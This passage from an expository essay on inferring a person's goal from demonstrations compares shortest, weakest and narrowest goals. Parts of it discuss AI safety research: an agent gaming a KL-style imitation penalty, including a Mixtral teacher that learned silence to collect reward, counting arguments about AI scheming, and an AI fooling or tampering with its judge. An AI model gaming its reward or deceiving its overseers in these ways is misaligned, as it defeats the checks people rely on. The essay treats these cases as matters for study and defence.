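These results are good evidence for counting the examples when a learner sees only examples of what someone wants. However, the researchers drew their training examples at random, which suits a score that assumes random draws, and a person fetching mugs may not choose them at random. Their method also treats the examples as a set, so three trips for the same mug would count as one example. In the house, the narrowest goal would then save only about 2 bits on the examples compared with "mug", however often the demonstrator repeated herself. If specifying three extra values took more bits than that, the learner would choose "mug".

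### Dangers that nobody demonstrated

The main safety objection to short goals is that they leave out precautions. Suppose one object in a hundred has traces of weedkiller on it, and the demonstrator has never fetched or refused a contaminated object. "Mug" and "clean mug" then fit the evidence equally well. The shortest-fit rule adds a clause only when the examples require it, so it selects "mug".

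The two-part code can add the clause without a refusal, but only after many demonstrations. Excluding 1% of the mugs saves log₂(1/0.99), or about 0.0145 bits, per demonstration. If "clean" adds 3 bits to the goal, the savings exceed that after 207 demonstrations. If only one mug in 10,000 is contaminated, this takes about 20,800 demonstrations. The calculation doesn't include how much harm weedkiller does, so excluding a deadly hazard takes as many demonstrations as excluding a harmless blemish of the same rarity.

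A refusal is much more informative. If the demonstrator turns down one contaminated mug, the learner has to choose a goal that excludes it. But it may still choose the wrong goal. If the mug was blue, for example, "red" excludes it and is as short as any goal that fits.

On the other hand, preferring short goals also keeps out strange and dangerous clauses. "A mug, until the learner is strong enough to carry off the whole cupboard" is also longer than "mug". Whether the preference makes a learner safer depends partly on which kind of missing clause matters more. A learner that weights goals by length, rather than choosing only the shortest, still gives the strange goals some weight.

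### Simple behaviour that no demonstrator would show

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that this leftover weight can be dangerous. They consider a common safety measure, in which an agent pursues a reward but is penalized for departing from what an imitator of trusted people would do. Their imitator is Solomonoff's learner, trained on what those people did.

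1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrators well, and an event that has never happened in the training data.
2. Another program makes the same predictions until that event, and afterwards predicts behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward.
3. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, which is small if the event and the reward are both easy to describe.
4. Both programs have predicted the past equally well, so the evidence has not changed their relative weights. The second keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.

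This is Goodman's construction again, except that the extra clause now lowers the probability. If Δ is 20 bits, the imitator gives the new behaviour a probability of roughly one in a million, even if the demonstrators would never do it. An imitator acting on its own would hardly ever behave that way. But a reward-seeking agent can seek out the behaviour, and the penalty for doing so is small because the imitator gives it a nonzero probability.

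The researchers also used the language model Mixtral in an experiment where an agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The agent had a fixed limit on how far it could depart from the model's ordinary behaviour over a whole conversation. With the larger of two limits, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the scoring program rated as neutral, giving the agent half the maximum reward. Most of the departure came at the start, because once the conversation had gone quiet, the model itself predicted more silence. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the original model's teaching above this agent's 89% of the time.

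The experiment supports the claim that an agent can easily steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people rarely show. It does not test whether behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward is generally simple, which the theory also requires. Mixtral is also very different from Solomonoff's learner, as the researchers acknowledge.

More data does not fully solve the problem. Solomonoff's learner converges on the truth, but that guarantee concerns the situations demonstrators actually get into. A stray probability of one in a million adds only about one in a trillion to a squared error, so the imitator can satisfy the guarantee and still leave the agent an opening. Data about the event itself does help, because demonstrators who carry on as usual refute the program that predicted a change, but other events will still be new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest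 event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Another reply is that the learner needs a better prior. If the prior penalised every "until something new happens" clause by an extra 100 bits, goals with such clauses would have negligible probability. But people's real goals have exceptions too, such as leaving the good plates in the cupboard when more than twelve guests come, and with this penalty the learner would need far more evidence to learn those exceptions. A prior that penalised only the bad exceptions would need knowledge about people, which the length of a description does not provide.

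Cohen and colleagues prefer to change how the imitator uses its hypotheses. Their "pessimistic" imitator gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any of its leading hypotheses, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. If the true description of the demonstrators is among those hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrators would. It asks for help less often over time, but the researchers had no practical way to compute it.

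## Choosing the weakest goal

A goal's length depends on the vocabulary used to describe it, but merely renaming things doesn't change how many outcomes the goal accepts. In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Bennett (2023) writes that "explanations should be no more specific than necessary". Of all the hypotheses that fit the examples, he proposes choosing the one that accepts the most outcomes (the one with the largest extension), which he argues is the most likely to hold in new cases.

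### Statements, policies and tasks

Bennett's definitions are easier to follow in a smaller house, where every object is a red or blue mug or bowl. The *vocabulary* is a finite set of facts, here "red", "blue", "mug" and "bowl". A *statement* is any set of facts that can be true together, so "red mug" is a statement but "red and blue" is not. There are nine statements, including the empty one. A statement's *extension* is the set of all statements that contain every fact in it, and its *weakness* is the size of that set. "Mug" has a weakness of three because its extension is "mug", "red mug" and "blue mug", while "red mug" has a weakness of one because its extension contains only itself.

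This way of counting includes partial descriptions as well as complete objects. In the sixteen-object house, a goal that requires *k* values would have a weakness of 3⁴⁻ᵏ instead of 2⁴⁻ᵏ, but the order of the goals would stay the same.

A *task* consists of inputs and correct outputs. An input describes part of a situation, and an output completes the description. Given the input "red", the possible outputs are "red", "red mug" and "red bowl", and the task specifies which of them are correct. A *policy* is a statement that limits the outputs. It is correct for a task if, of all the outputs possible for the task's inputs, it allows exactly the correct ones. In symbols, E(I) ∩ E(π) = O, where E(I) is the set of possible outputs, E(π) is the extension of the policy, and O is the set of correct outputs. (These are the terms of Bennett's later papers. The 2023 paper has situations, decisions and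 hypotheses instead.)

A task is the *child* of another task, its *parent*, if the parent has all the child's inputs and correct outputs, plus some further inputs. The examples a learner has seen form a child task. Among the policies that are correct for the child, the learner tries to pick one that is also correct for the parent. Suppose the only input so far is "red", and the only correct output is "red mug". Two policies are correct, "mug" and "red mug", and Bennett's rule selects "mug".

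### Weakest and most general

A weakest goal always lies on Mitchell's general boundary, because a fitting goal that accepted everything it accepts and more would have a larger extension. But a goal on the boundary is not always a weakest goal. Suppose the demonstrator in the sixteen-object house also refuses two objects in the office, a red, full bowl and a blue, full mug. "Red" and "mug" no longer fit, but "red mug" does, and no other fitting goal accepts everything it accepts. It is therefore on the general boundary, along with "empty" and "in the kitchen". Those two accept 8 objects each and "red mug" accepts 4, so the weakest-goal rule discards "red mug".

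A learner that compared goals only by containment would have no reason to discard "red mug". Counting the outcomes each goal accepts provides a reason, but dividing the outcomes more finely can reverse the ranking. If the learner distinguished ten patterns on red mugs, "red mug" would accept 40 outcomes and the other two goals 26 each.

The rule also needs a restricted class of goals. If any set of objects could be a goal, the weakest one that fits the original evidence would be "anything except a blue, full bowl in the office", which accepts 15 of the 16 objects. The learner would then fetch any object the demonstrator had not yet refused. Bennett's policies are conjunctions of facts, so his choice of vocabulary excludes such goals, unless the vocabulary contains a fact that expresses one.

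### A shorter policy and a weaker one

Bennett proves by example that a short goal need not be a weak one. The example has eleven facts, labelled by letters, and six statements. The known inputs are {a, b} and {e, b}.

| Statement | Possible output for a known input? | Correct? | Allowed by {z} | Allowed by {j, k} | Allowed by {j} |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a b c d j k z | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
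| e b c d k | yes | no | no | no | no |
| a f c d j | no | – | no | no | yes |
| e b g d j k z | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| a f c h j k | no | – | no | yes | yes |
| e f g h j k | no | – | no | yes | yes |

Bennett lists two correct policies. {z} is shorter, with one fact and an extension of 2, and {j, k} is weaker, with two facts and an extension of 4. But the list is incomplete, because {j} alone also allows exactly the two correct outputs. It has an extension of 5, which makes it the weakest policy, and it is as short as {z}. The example therefore shows that a longer policy can be weaker than a shorter one, but choosing the shortest policy doesn't conflict with choosing the weakest, since {j} satisfies both rules. *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), Bennett's doctoral thesis, repeats the example unchanged.

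Adding b to the third statement fixes the mistake. The statement becomes a possible but incorrect output, so {j} no longer fits. {z} is then the only shortest policy, and {j, k} is the only weakest one.

### Counting the tasks that a policy solves

Bennett's main theorem is that choosing the weakest policy gives the best chance of learning the parent from the child. The argument has four steps.

1. All policies that are correct for the child allow the same outputs for the child's inputs.
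2. They can therefore differ only on the remaining outputs, and a weaker policy allows more of those.
3. If there are *u* remaining outputs and a policy allows *b* of them, it is correct for 2ᵇ of the 2ᵘ possible parents.
4. All tasks are equally likely, so the policy is correct for the parent with probability 2ᵇ/2ᵘ, which is highest for the weakest policy.

The first two steps follow from the definitions, but the third does not seem to. For any set of inputs, a policy allows one set of outputs, and it is correct only if those are exactly the correct outputs. So a policy solves one task for each set of inputs, however weak it is.

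This is easy to check in the small house, which is not Bennett's example. The learner knows that "red mug" is the only correct output for "red", and then receives the input "blue". The possible outputs are "blue", "blue mug" and "blue bowl". Any combination of these could be correct, including none, so there are eight possible parents with these two inputs and the same correct output for "red". The policy "mug" is correct only for the parent in which "blue mug" is the sole correct output for "blue". The policy "red mug" is correct only for the parent in which no output for "blue" is correct. The two policies tie here and for every other set of inputs, but Bennett's formula gives "mug" four parents and "red mug" one.

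The formula would be right under a more lenient standard, where a policy succeeds if it allows every correct output, even if it also allows incorrect ones. "Mug" would then also succeed in the parent where no blue output is correct, even though the learner might fetch a blue mug.

Which rule is best depends on the standard. In the sixteen-object house, 16,384 sets of objects fit the evidence. If the demonstrator is equally likely to want any of these sets, the chances are as follows.

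| Inferred goal | Unseen objects it accepts | Chance that it is exactly right | Chance that it accepts everything wanted | Chance that it accepts nothing unwanted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mug | 7 | 1 in 16,384 | 1 in 128 | 1 in 128 |
| red mug | 3 | 1 in 16,384 | 1 in 2,048 | 1 in 8 |
| red, empty mug | 1 | 1 in 16,384 | 1 in 8,192 | 1 in 2 |
| red, empty mug in the kitchen | 0 | 1 in 16,384 | 1 in 16,384 | certain |

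If the inferred goal has to be exactly right, all the rules perform equally well, much as they do in the no-free-lunch theorem. Equal probabilities alone don't favour the weakest goal or the narrowest. The weakest is best if only omissions count as failures, and the narrowest is best if only unwanted objects do.

In a second proof, Bennett concludes that weakness is necessary for the best chance of success. A policy can't be correct for the parent if it allows fewer outputs than the parent has correct outputs, so a larger policy is more likely to be large enough. That is true, but a policy can be large enough and still be incorrect. If the demonstrator wants mugs, "red" is wrong even though it is exactly as large as "mug".

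### Bennett's revisions

In the thesis, Bennett revises the proof and credits the AI researcher Nora Belrose with pointing out that he had miscounted the tasks. He now counts two tasks as one if they have the same correct outputs, reasoning that they represent the same goal in different circumstances.

This does give weaker policies an advantage. In the small house, "mug" can be exactly right for three sets of correct outputs, depending on the inputs, and "red mug" for only one. (The formula still gives four for "mug", because it includes a set that no choice of inputs produces.) But the revision also merges tasks that a policy solves with tasks that it fails. Take two tasks in which "red mug" is the only correct output. "Mug" solves the first, where the inputs are "red" and "red bowl", because no blue object comes up. It fails the second, where the inputs are "red" and "blue", because it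 allows a blue mug. In Bennett's revised count, these are a single task that "mug" solves. *A Formal Theory of Optimal Learning with Experimental Results* (Bennett, 2025), a two-page summary of the thesis, keeps the exact-match definition and repeats that maximising weakness is necessary and sufficient.

*Why Does Life Exist?* (Bennett, March 2026) replaces the definition. It considers systems that have survived so far and now face new requirements. A system survives if its policy forbids none of the outcomes that become required. If every set of unseen outcomes is equally likely to become required, the chance of survival is exactly 2ᵇ/2ᵘ, so the old formula is now correct. A weaker result holds for any *exchangeable* distribution, meaning one in which the probability of a set of requirements depends only on its size. Under such a distribution, allowing more outcomes never reduces the chance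 of survival.

The paper tests the rule in 200 artificial worlds, each with 48 outcomes described by ten yes-or-no features. A policy has to satisfy two fixed commitments and allow the four outcomes observed so far, but it may also include commitments to features that those four share by accident. On average, the weakest policy's log survival probability was 1.674 bits higher than a randomly picked policy's, which makes it about three times as likely to survive. Both still typically had less than a one in ten billion chance of surviving, because on average half of the 44 unseen outcomes become required. Bennett didn't include the shortest policy in this comparison. He also notes that the advantage can reverse if new requirements are structured enough.

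The proof of this version works, but it assumes that permissiveness carries no penalty. A policy that allowed everything would survive any requirement. That may be a reasonable model of some threats to an organism, which dies if it can't do what its surroundings demand. It is a poor model of a request for a mug, because the person asking also wants the learner not to bring other things. She may not even need the learner to accept every suitable mug, since one is enough. How bad it is to accept a wrong object or reject a suitable one is a separate question, and this rule assumes an answer by giving the first mistake no penalty.

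*The Wrong Razor* (June 2026) makes the most recent claim, that the weakest correct policy is optimal when the unseen requirements are exchangeable. For continuous outcomes, which can't be counted, the paper replaces the count with a measure of size, μ. Relabeling the outcomes does not change the result, but someone has to choose the measure, just as someone had to decide whether to distinguish ten patterns on red mugs.

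### The experiments with binary arithmetic

Bennett also compared the two rules on binary addition and multiplication. Each problem had four bits of input and four bits of output, so a complete task had 16 correct examples. Bennett gave a search program some of these examples, and it looked for policies that fit them, then selected one of the weakest and one of the shortest. Bennett then checked whether each policy was correct for the complete task. For addition, the success rates with the fewest and the most examples were as follows.

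| Examples given, out of 16 | Weakest policy | Shortest policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.68 | 0.24 |

Across both operations, the weakest policy succeeded between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest. Some of Bennett's later papers describe this as an improvement of 110% to 500%, but 1.1 times as often is an improvement of only 10%.

The success rates are better evidence for weakness than the theorem is, because a policy that allowed any wrong outputs failed, even if it also allowed all the correct ones. The paper also reports the average share of correct outputs that each policy allowed, but that figure ignores wrong outputs. It is less clear why weakness helped. The proof assumes that tasks are drawn at random from all possible tasks, and addition and multiplication were not. One possible reason is that an arithmetical rule covers every pair of numbers. A policy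 that describes only some of the 16 cases can't be right, and the shortest policy may often have been one of those. If so, the result depends on the chosen operations having broad rules, and on a vocabulary in which the weakest fitting policy did not allow too much.

The weakest policy's advantage over the shortest is also smallest when the learner knows few cases, as it would after a handful of demonstrations. With six of the 16 cases known, the two policies did about equally well at addition, and both usually failed. When the learner knew 14, it had only two left to get wrong.

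Bennett calls the losing rule minimum description length, but it was the shortest-fit rule. The experiments did not test a two-part code, which would have moved away from weak policies as examples accumulated.

### Why short rules often work

If weakness is what matters, it is puzzling that short hypotheses do so well in practice. Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, explains this through the vocabulary. Imagine a vocabulary with a fact for every possible set of states of the world. A single fact could then express any policy, all policies would be equally short, and a preference for short ones would be useless. (Strictly, this requires treating two statements as the same whenever they are true in the same states. Bennett's definition of an extension does not quite do that, since it looks at which facts a statement contains.)

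Real vocabularies are finite, so some policies need more facts than others. If weak policies have short forms, a learner that prefers short policies will tend to choose weak ones. Length then predicts success without causing it. Bennett compares this to ambulances. People who ride in an ambulance are more likely to die, but only because badly injured people are more likely to need one.

He argues that useful vocabularies will usually have this property. People design programming languages to be versatile, and natural selection favours organisms that can adapt, so both should end up with compact ways of expressing broad rules. The language of the house has the property because each extra value makes a goal longer and halves the number of objects it accepts. If the language also included the word "or", a longer goal could accept more objects. "Red or a mug" is longer than "red", but it accepts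 12 objects instead of 8.

Ordinary English follows the pattern only loosely. "Drinking vessel" is longer than "mug" and covers more, presumably because people talk about mugs more often. If people give short names to the things they often want, short goals will be good guesses whether or not they are weak. Bennett's explanation also relies on the 2023 proof. If that proof doesn't establish that weak policies generalise best, a correlation between shortness and weakness doesn't explain why short policies generalise.

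The two rules differ less sharply than the titles of Bennett's papers suggest. *The Wrong Razor* shows that, for any finite list of hypotheses, any set of positive starting weights matches the weights of some code to within a factor of two. Bennett's side takes this as a reason to distrust simplicity, because a learner with almost any preference can be described as preferring short hypotheses. But that includes a learner that gives more weight to weak goals.

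### Are all tasks equally likely?

The 2023 theorem assumes that every task is equally likely. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) defends this by arguing that any other distribution would mean the environment favored some goals over others. The thesis adds that assuming anything else would be unnecessary.

But a learner that watches someone fetch mugs is trying to find out what the demonstrator prefers. Unlike the environment, the demonstrator has preferences, and equal weights describe them as badly here as in the no-free-lunch theorem.

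Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised this style of reasoning in a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They were replying to the argument that training will probably produce AI systems that scheme against their developers, because most of the goals that fit the training lead to scheming. They pointed out that, by the same reasoning, neural networks should almost never generalise, since the great majority of functions that fit the training data get new data wrong, yet networks do generalise. Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, under which people give equal probability to all possibilities when they have no reason to favour any. Its answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

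Bennett's proof is a clear example of this. If all tasks are equally likely, "mug" and "red mug" have the same chance of being correct. For the same demonstrator, "mug" does better if all sets of correct outputs are equally likely and Bennett's merged tasks count as solved.

The exchangeable distributions of 2026 are less restrictive because they allow any belief about how many new outcomes will matter, but they still rule out beliefs about which ones will. After watching the demonstrator fetch a dozen red mugs, a learner with such a distribution considers a blue bowl just as likely as a blue mug to be the next thing she wants. Most people would guess the mug, and this sort of knowledge about which outcomes are likely to matter makes it possible to infer a goal from a few examples.

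### From tasks to what a person wants

Bennett writes mainly about intelligence in general and says little about learning from demonstrators. The 2023 paper mentions inferring linguistic meaning and intent only at the end. But in the paper on computational dualism, Bennett calls a correct policy the goal of its task and describes learning such a policy as goal learning, so the theory would apply to the house if demonstrations provided the information that his tasks provide.

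Demonstrations usually provide less information than a child task, which specifies every correct output for the inputs seen so far, so all other outputs are wrong. Suppose the input is "in the kitchen", and the demonstrator fetches a red, empty mug. If that is the only correct output, then fetching a blue mug from the kitchen would be a mistake, so "mug" is not a correct policy. "Red" and "empty" are ruled out for the same reason. Only "red, empty mug" and "red, empty mug in the kitchen" remain, and the first is weaker. So if the learner takes Bennett's definition literally, choosing the weakest policy gives a goal that accepts only 2 of the 16 objects.

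If the learner instead treats the mug as one acceptable object among possibly many, all the goals that accept it still fit. If the demonstrations include no refusals, the weakest goal would be to accept everything, which the shortest-fit rule would also choose. The difference between the two readings matters for organisms too. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (Bennett, Welsh and Ciaunica, 2024) treats the history of a living organism as a child task that defines fit behaviour by example. But an animal that has survived by eating one kind of berry cannot infer from this alone that every other kind is poisonous, or that any of them is safe.

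The thesis suggests that choosing the weakest policy could save a learner from collecting more data. As examples accumulate, fewer policies fit, until perhaps only one remains. Bennett reasons that this last policy would be a weakest one, so the learner could pick it at the start. That works if the demonstrator's goal is among the weakest that fit the first few examples. But if she wants empty mugs, her refusal of a full mug would rule out the goal "mug", and a learner that stopped collecting examples before seeing that refusal would keep bringing her full ones.

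## Choosing the narrowest goal

Under Bennett's rule, a learner infers the broadest goal that fits the demonstrations. A learner could instead start with a goal that nothing satisfies and widen it only as far as each demonstration requires. This learner would often leave suitable mugs on the shelf, but it would rarely bring back something the demonstrator didn't want.

### The Find-S procedure

Mitchell's textbook chapter, *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, describes a simple procedure of this kind, called Find-S.

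1. Start with a goal that accepts nothing.
2. After the first demonstration, require every value of the demonstrated object.
3. After each later demonstration, drop any required value that the new object lacks.
4. Ignore refusals.

From the first demonstration in the house, Find-S infers the goal "red, empty mug in the kitchen". The next two demonstrations repeat the first, so the goal stays the same. Suppose the demonstrator wants an empty mug of any colour from either room. When she fetches a blue, empty mug from the kitchen, Find-S drops "red". When she fetches a red, empty mug from the office, it drops "in the kitchen". That leaves "empty mug", which no correct demonstration will change.

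A demonstrator who was trying to teach could lead the learner to the right goal with two objects, a red, empty mug in the kitchen and a blue, empty mug in the office, because all they have in common is that they are mugs and they are empty. If she picked empty mugs at random, the learner would have an 88% chance of reaching the right goal after five.

### When there is a single narrowest goal

Find-S works because conjunctions always have a single narrowest goal that fits. For example, if the goals "red" and "mug" both accept the demonstrated object, the objects they both accept are the red mugs, and "red mug" is also a candidate goal. A class of goals is *closed under intersection* if any two of its goals can be combined this way. In such a class, the outcomes that all the fitting goals accept form a candidate goal that is narrower than any other that fits.

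Other classes can have several narrowest goals that fit the same demonstrations. Suppose a goal is a list of values and an object needs only one of them, as in "red or a mug". After the original demonstrations, "red", "mug", "empty" and "in the kitchen" are all as narrow as possible, and none lies inside another. The learner has to pick one, and any of the four could accept things the demonstrator doesn't want.

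If there is a single narrowest goal, the goal the learner infers can be too narrow but never too broad. The true goal fits the demonstrations, so the narrowest goal lies inside it, and the demonstrator would accept everything the learner accepts. Find-S can therefore ignore refusals, since the goal it infers already rejects everything the demonstrator refuses. The argument assumes that the true goal is in the class and that every demonstration is correct.

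*Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (Sharma and Sun, 2025) cites a theorem by B. K. Natarajan that gives the exact condition for learning without ever accepting an unwanted outcome. The condition is slightly weaker than closure under intersection. Whenever goals in the class fit a set of verdicts, one of those goals must lie inside all the others. The class must also have a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of cases that its goals can label in every possible combination.

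### The tightest rectangle

The standard example uses measurements instead of attributes. Suppose the demonstrator accepts a mug if its height and width each fall within some range. Her goal is then a rectangle on a chart of height against width. The learner sees random mugs with her verdict on each, and infers the smallest rectangle that contains all the mugs she accepted. This rectangle lies inside the true one.

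Lecture notes from Tel Aviv University derive how many mugs the learner needs. Let ε be the largest acceptable error rate, and δ the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it.

1. Along each inner edge of the true rectangle, mark a strip just wide enough that a random mug falls in it with probability ε/4.
2. If at least one of the mugs falls in each strip, the region that the learner's rectangle misses lies within the strips, so its probability is at most ε.
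3. The chance that *m* random mugs all miss a given strip is (1 − ε/4)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm/4).
4. The chance that they miss at least one of the four strips is therefore at most 4e^(−εm/4). This is no more than δ if m ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ).

176 mugs are enough for an error rate of 10% with 95% confidence. With 17 mugs or fewer, the bound on the error rate exceeds 100% at the same confidence, so it is useless to a learner with a handful of demonstrations.

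*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proves that, in any class closed under intersection, a learner that cautiously chooses the narrowest goal needs at most a constant factor more examples than the best possible method.

The bound on the error rate holds only if new mugs come from the same source as the old ones, but the guarantee against accepting unwanted mugs holds wherever they come from. In a shop with mugs of different sizes, the learner might reject nearly everything the demonstrator would like, but it would still accept nothing she would refuse. Since goal misgeneralization happens in new situations, the second guarantee is the best reason to prefer the narrowest goal.

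### Outcomes that change in order to be accepted

The narrowest goal has a second advantage when something is actively searching for outcomes that the goal accepts. In *PAC Learning with Improvements*, Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025) study people who can change themselves to meet a published standard. Suppose borrowers with a credit score of at least 600 are reliable, and anyone can raise their score by up to 20 points through real improvements, such as paying off debts. A lender that sets its cut-off anywhere from 600 to 620 makes no errors, by the paper's definition, because everyone it accepts is reliable and every reliable borrower can qualify, raising their score if necessary. But if it sets the cut-off at 590, people with lower scores will raise them to 590 and stop there, still below 600.

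The two kinds of error are therefore no longer equally bad. People can improve enough to meet a standard that is slightly too strict, while a standard that is too lax attracts people it should keep out. Attias and colleagues prove that the narrowest-goal learner works for any pattern of such movement if the class is closed under intersection and has a finite VC dimension. In their experiments on three real datasets and one synthetic one, cautious classifiers sometimes made more errors at first, but the errors fell quickly as people improved, in some cases to zero.

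A robot fetching mugs doesn't encounter objects at random either. It searches for an object that fits its goal, and if even one unsuitable object fits, that object may be the easiest to reach.

### Learning from positive examples alone

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked what a learner can work out from correct examples alone, with a child who hears only correct sentences in mind. The learner receives an endless sequence of sentences from some language, in which every sentence of the language eventually appears, and it guesses the language after each one. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guess is right and stays the same. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) calls his results "drastically negative".

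Suppose a demonstrator chooses from an endless catalogue of numbered mugs. The candidate goals are "mug 1", "mugs 1 to 2", "mugs 1 to 3" and so on, along with "any mug". If the true goal is "mugs 1 to 3" and the learner guesses "any mug", no demonstration will contradict that guess. If the learner always guesses the narrowest goal, it will get every limited goal right but never arrive at "any mug", because it will always assume the list stops at the highest number shown so far. Any compromise between these strategies also fails, because a demonstrator who wants any mug could repeat mugs 1 to 3 until the learner guesses "mugs 1 to 3", then add mug 4 until it guesses "mugs 1 to 4", and so on, so the learner would keep changing its guess forever.

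Dana Angluin found the exact condition for success in 1980. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) restates it. Each language needs a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its sentences that is not fully contained in any language of the class that lies strictly inside it. The learner also needs a way to find the tell-tales. "Any mug" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of mugs also fits "mugs 1 to n" for some n. In the house, "empty mug" has a tell-tale of two objects, the same pair that a good teacher would choose.

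Linguists turned this reasoning into the *subset principle*: if one language lies inside another and both fit the evidence, the learner should guess the smaller one. Johnson (2004) sets out the related argument that, without negative evidence, something must keep a child from settling on a language more expressive than the true one. The same principle applies in the house. Suppose the demonstrator wants an empty mug. If the learner guesses "mug", her demonstrations will never correct it, because everything she fetches will be a mug. If it guesses "red, empty mug in the kitchen", it can discover that the guess is too narrow the next time she fetches a blue mug.

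This assumes that she keeps demonstrating. Once the learner takes over the fetching, it can correct a guess that is too broad, because she complains when it brings a full mug, though by then it has made the mistake. If its guess is too narrow, it may never find out, because she accepts every red, empty mug it brings and has no reason to mention that blue ones would also be fine.

Gold's standard is also stricter than most tasks require. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes recent work in which the learner may give a short list of candidates and succeeds if the right one is on it. For the catalogue, a list containing the narrowest goal that fits and "any mug" is enough. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) reports another relaxation, in which the learner only has to produce new, valid sentences. This is possible for every countable collection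 of infinite languages. So a learner may eventually bring only acceptable things without ever knowing exactly what the goal is.

### Yudkowsky's conservative concepts

Unless something restricts the class of goals, the narrowest one is just a list of the demonstrations. In *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the online encyclopedia Arbital, AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed looking for a concept that is both simple and narrow. His first example is a number game in which someone says yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no to 4, 14 and 28.

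| Concept | Numbers it accepts | Yudkowsky's description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| odd numbers | infinitely many | simple |
| odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | simple and conservative |
| prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 | slightly more complicated, more conservative |
| 3, 5, 13 and 19 only | 4 | conservative but not simple |

Yudkowsky then applies this to an early proposal for making AI safe, to train a system on smiling faces as examples of good outcomes. A powerful system that learned the simplest concept might turn all the matter within reach into microscopic smiley faces, since these fit the concept and it can make far more of them than real smiles. A concept that is narrow as well as simple might require smiles on real people who are experiencing pleasure. Yudkowsky argues only that this is closer to what the designers meant. He doesn't consider it safe, because even a cautious system might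 produce the smiles by giving people heroin.

In the main example, an AI sees five burritos and five other things, and has to make a sixth burrito that is safe to eat. The concept it learns must be broader than the five exact arrangements of molecules it saw, or no sixth burrito would qualify. But the simplest concept won't exclude poison unless some of the negative examples were poisoned, just as the shortest goal in the house example leaves out weedkiller. Even then, a negative example containing botulinum toxin may not teach the AI to avoid ricin, and one containing ricin may not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. Yudkowsky hopes that a narrow concept would exclude poisons because none of the positive examples is poisonous.

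Find-S shows how this could happen. If "clean" is one of the attributes it records and the first mug is clean, its goal requires clean mugs from then on. When 1% of mugs were contaminated, the two-part code needed 207 demonstrations to add the same clause. This works only if Find-S records that attribute. Yudkowsky similarly points out that a safe burrito and a poisoned one can look identical in photographs, so the concept has to describe the burritos rather than the images.

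A reader suggested that the proposal amounted to a simple classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives. Yudkowsky replied that the training examples may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed. A heavy penalty for accepting the negative examples won't make the classifier reject poison if none of those examples contained it.

Yudkowsky extends the idea from outcomes to plans. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them instead of building molecular machines to assemble one. In a computer game, an AI that had only seen people move around on the ground would make a character carry a box across the room on foot, even if the character could fly. If an unusual step has real advantages, such as fewer side effects, the system could flag it and ask a person to check it before going ahead. Yudkowsky notes that this has the usual problems of relying on a person's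 judgement.

### Christiano's objections

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised two objections in March 2016. In the first, he suggested that the AI should consider many hypotheses about what a burrito is, and make whatever is most likely to be one (Christiano, 2016). Yudkowsky replied that this could still lead to something extreme. If the positive examples were fresh burritos and the negative ones stale, the AI might remove every trace of staleness, or make something fresher than any real burrito. It might even design an odd object whose appearance makes people certain that it is a burrito. He allowed that a rich enough set of hypotheses, perhaps including one that burritos can be too fresh, might prevent this, but he didn't think this was obvious.

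In the house example, the two proposals lead to the same choice while another red, empty mug from the kitchen is available. The narrowest goal accepts only such a mug, which is also the object most likely to be acceptable if all fifteen goals are equally likely. When none is left, the narrow learner brings nothing, whereas Christiano's rule picks an object that shares three of the four values and has a 7 in 15 chance of being acceptable. A learner that followed his rule would also need a minimum probability below which it does nothing.

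Three days later, Christiano (2016) distinguished two situations. In the first, which Christiano felt hopeless about, the AI has to extend the concept of a burrito correctly from examples. In the second, a burrito is whatever some judging process would approve, given enough time. A learner that earned reward from this judge, and could learn the concept "definitely a burrito", would have a strong incentive to make things that fit the concept, so designers would not need to build in conservatism by hand.

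Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judge that the AI couldn't tamper with, or fool with a poison its builders didn't know about. He also thought that generalising cautiously from a few burritos should be easier than defining an ideal judge. Christiano answered that much depends on how capable the judge has to be. If it checks only 1% of the burritos, it can use 50 times as much computation on each as the AI used to make it, and still use only half as much in total as the AI. He thought a judge modestly more powerful than the AI would probably be enough, but he wasn't certain, and he called this the biggest open problem for his approach.

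The objection is strong when a reliable judge exists. But a learner with only a handful of demonstrations is in the first of Christiano's two situations, for which he offers no better way to generalise.

### Temporal rules from positive examples

*Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm for finding a simple and narrow rule that describes sequences of events. The rule can be a formula with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until", or an automaton, a simple machine that reads a sequence and accepts or rejects it.

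With positive examples only, the smallest formula that fits is "true", which accepts every sequence, and the narrowest just lists the examples. The researchers therefore set a maximum size *n* and consider only rules within that size that accept all the examples. From these, they choose a rule whose accepted sequences do not strictly include those of any other.

1. Start with the one-state automaton that accepts every sequence.
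2. Ask a logic solver for an automaton with at most *n* states that accepts all the examples and strictly less than the current one.
3. If there is one, adopt it and repeat the second step. If not, stop.

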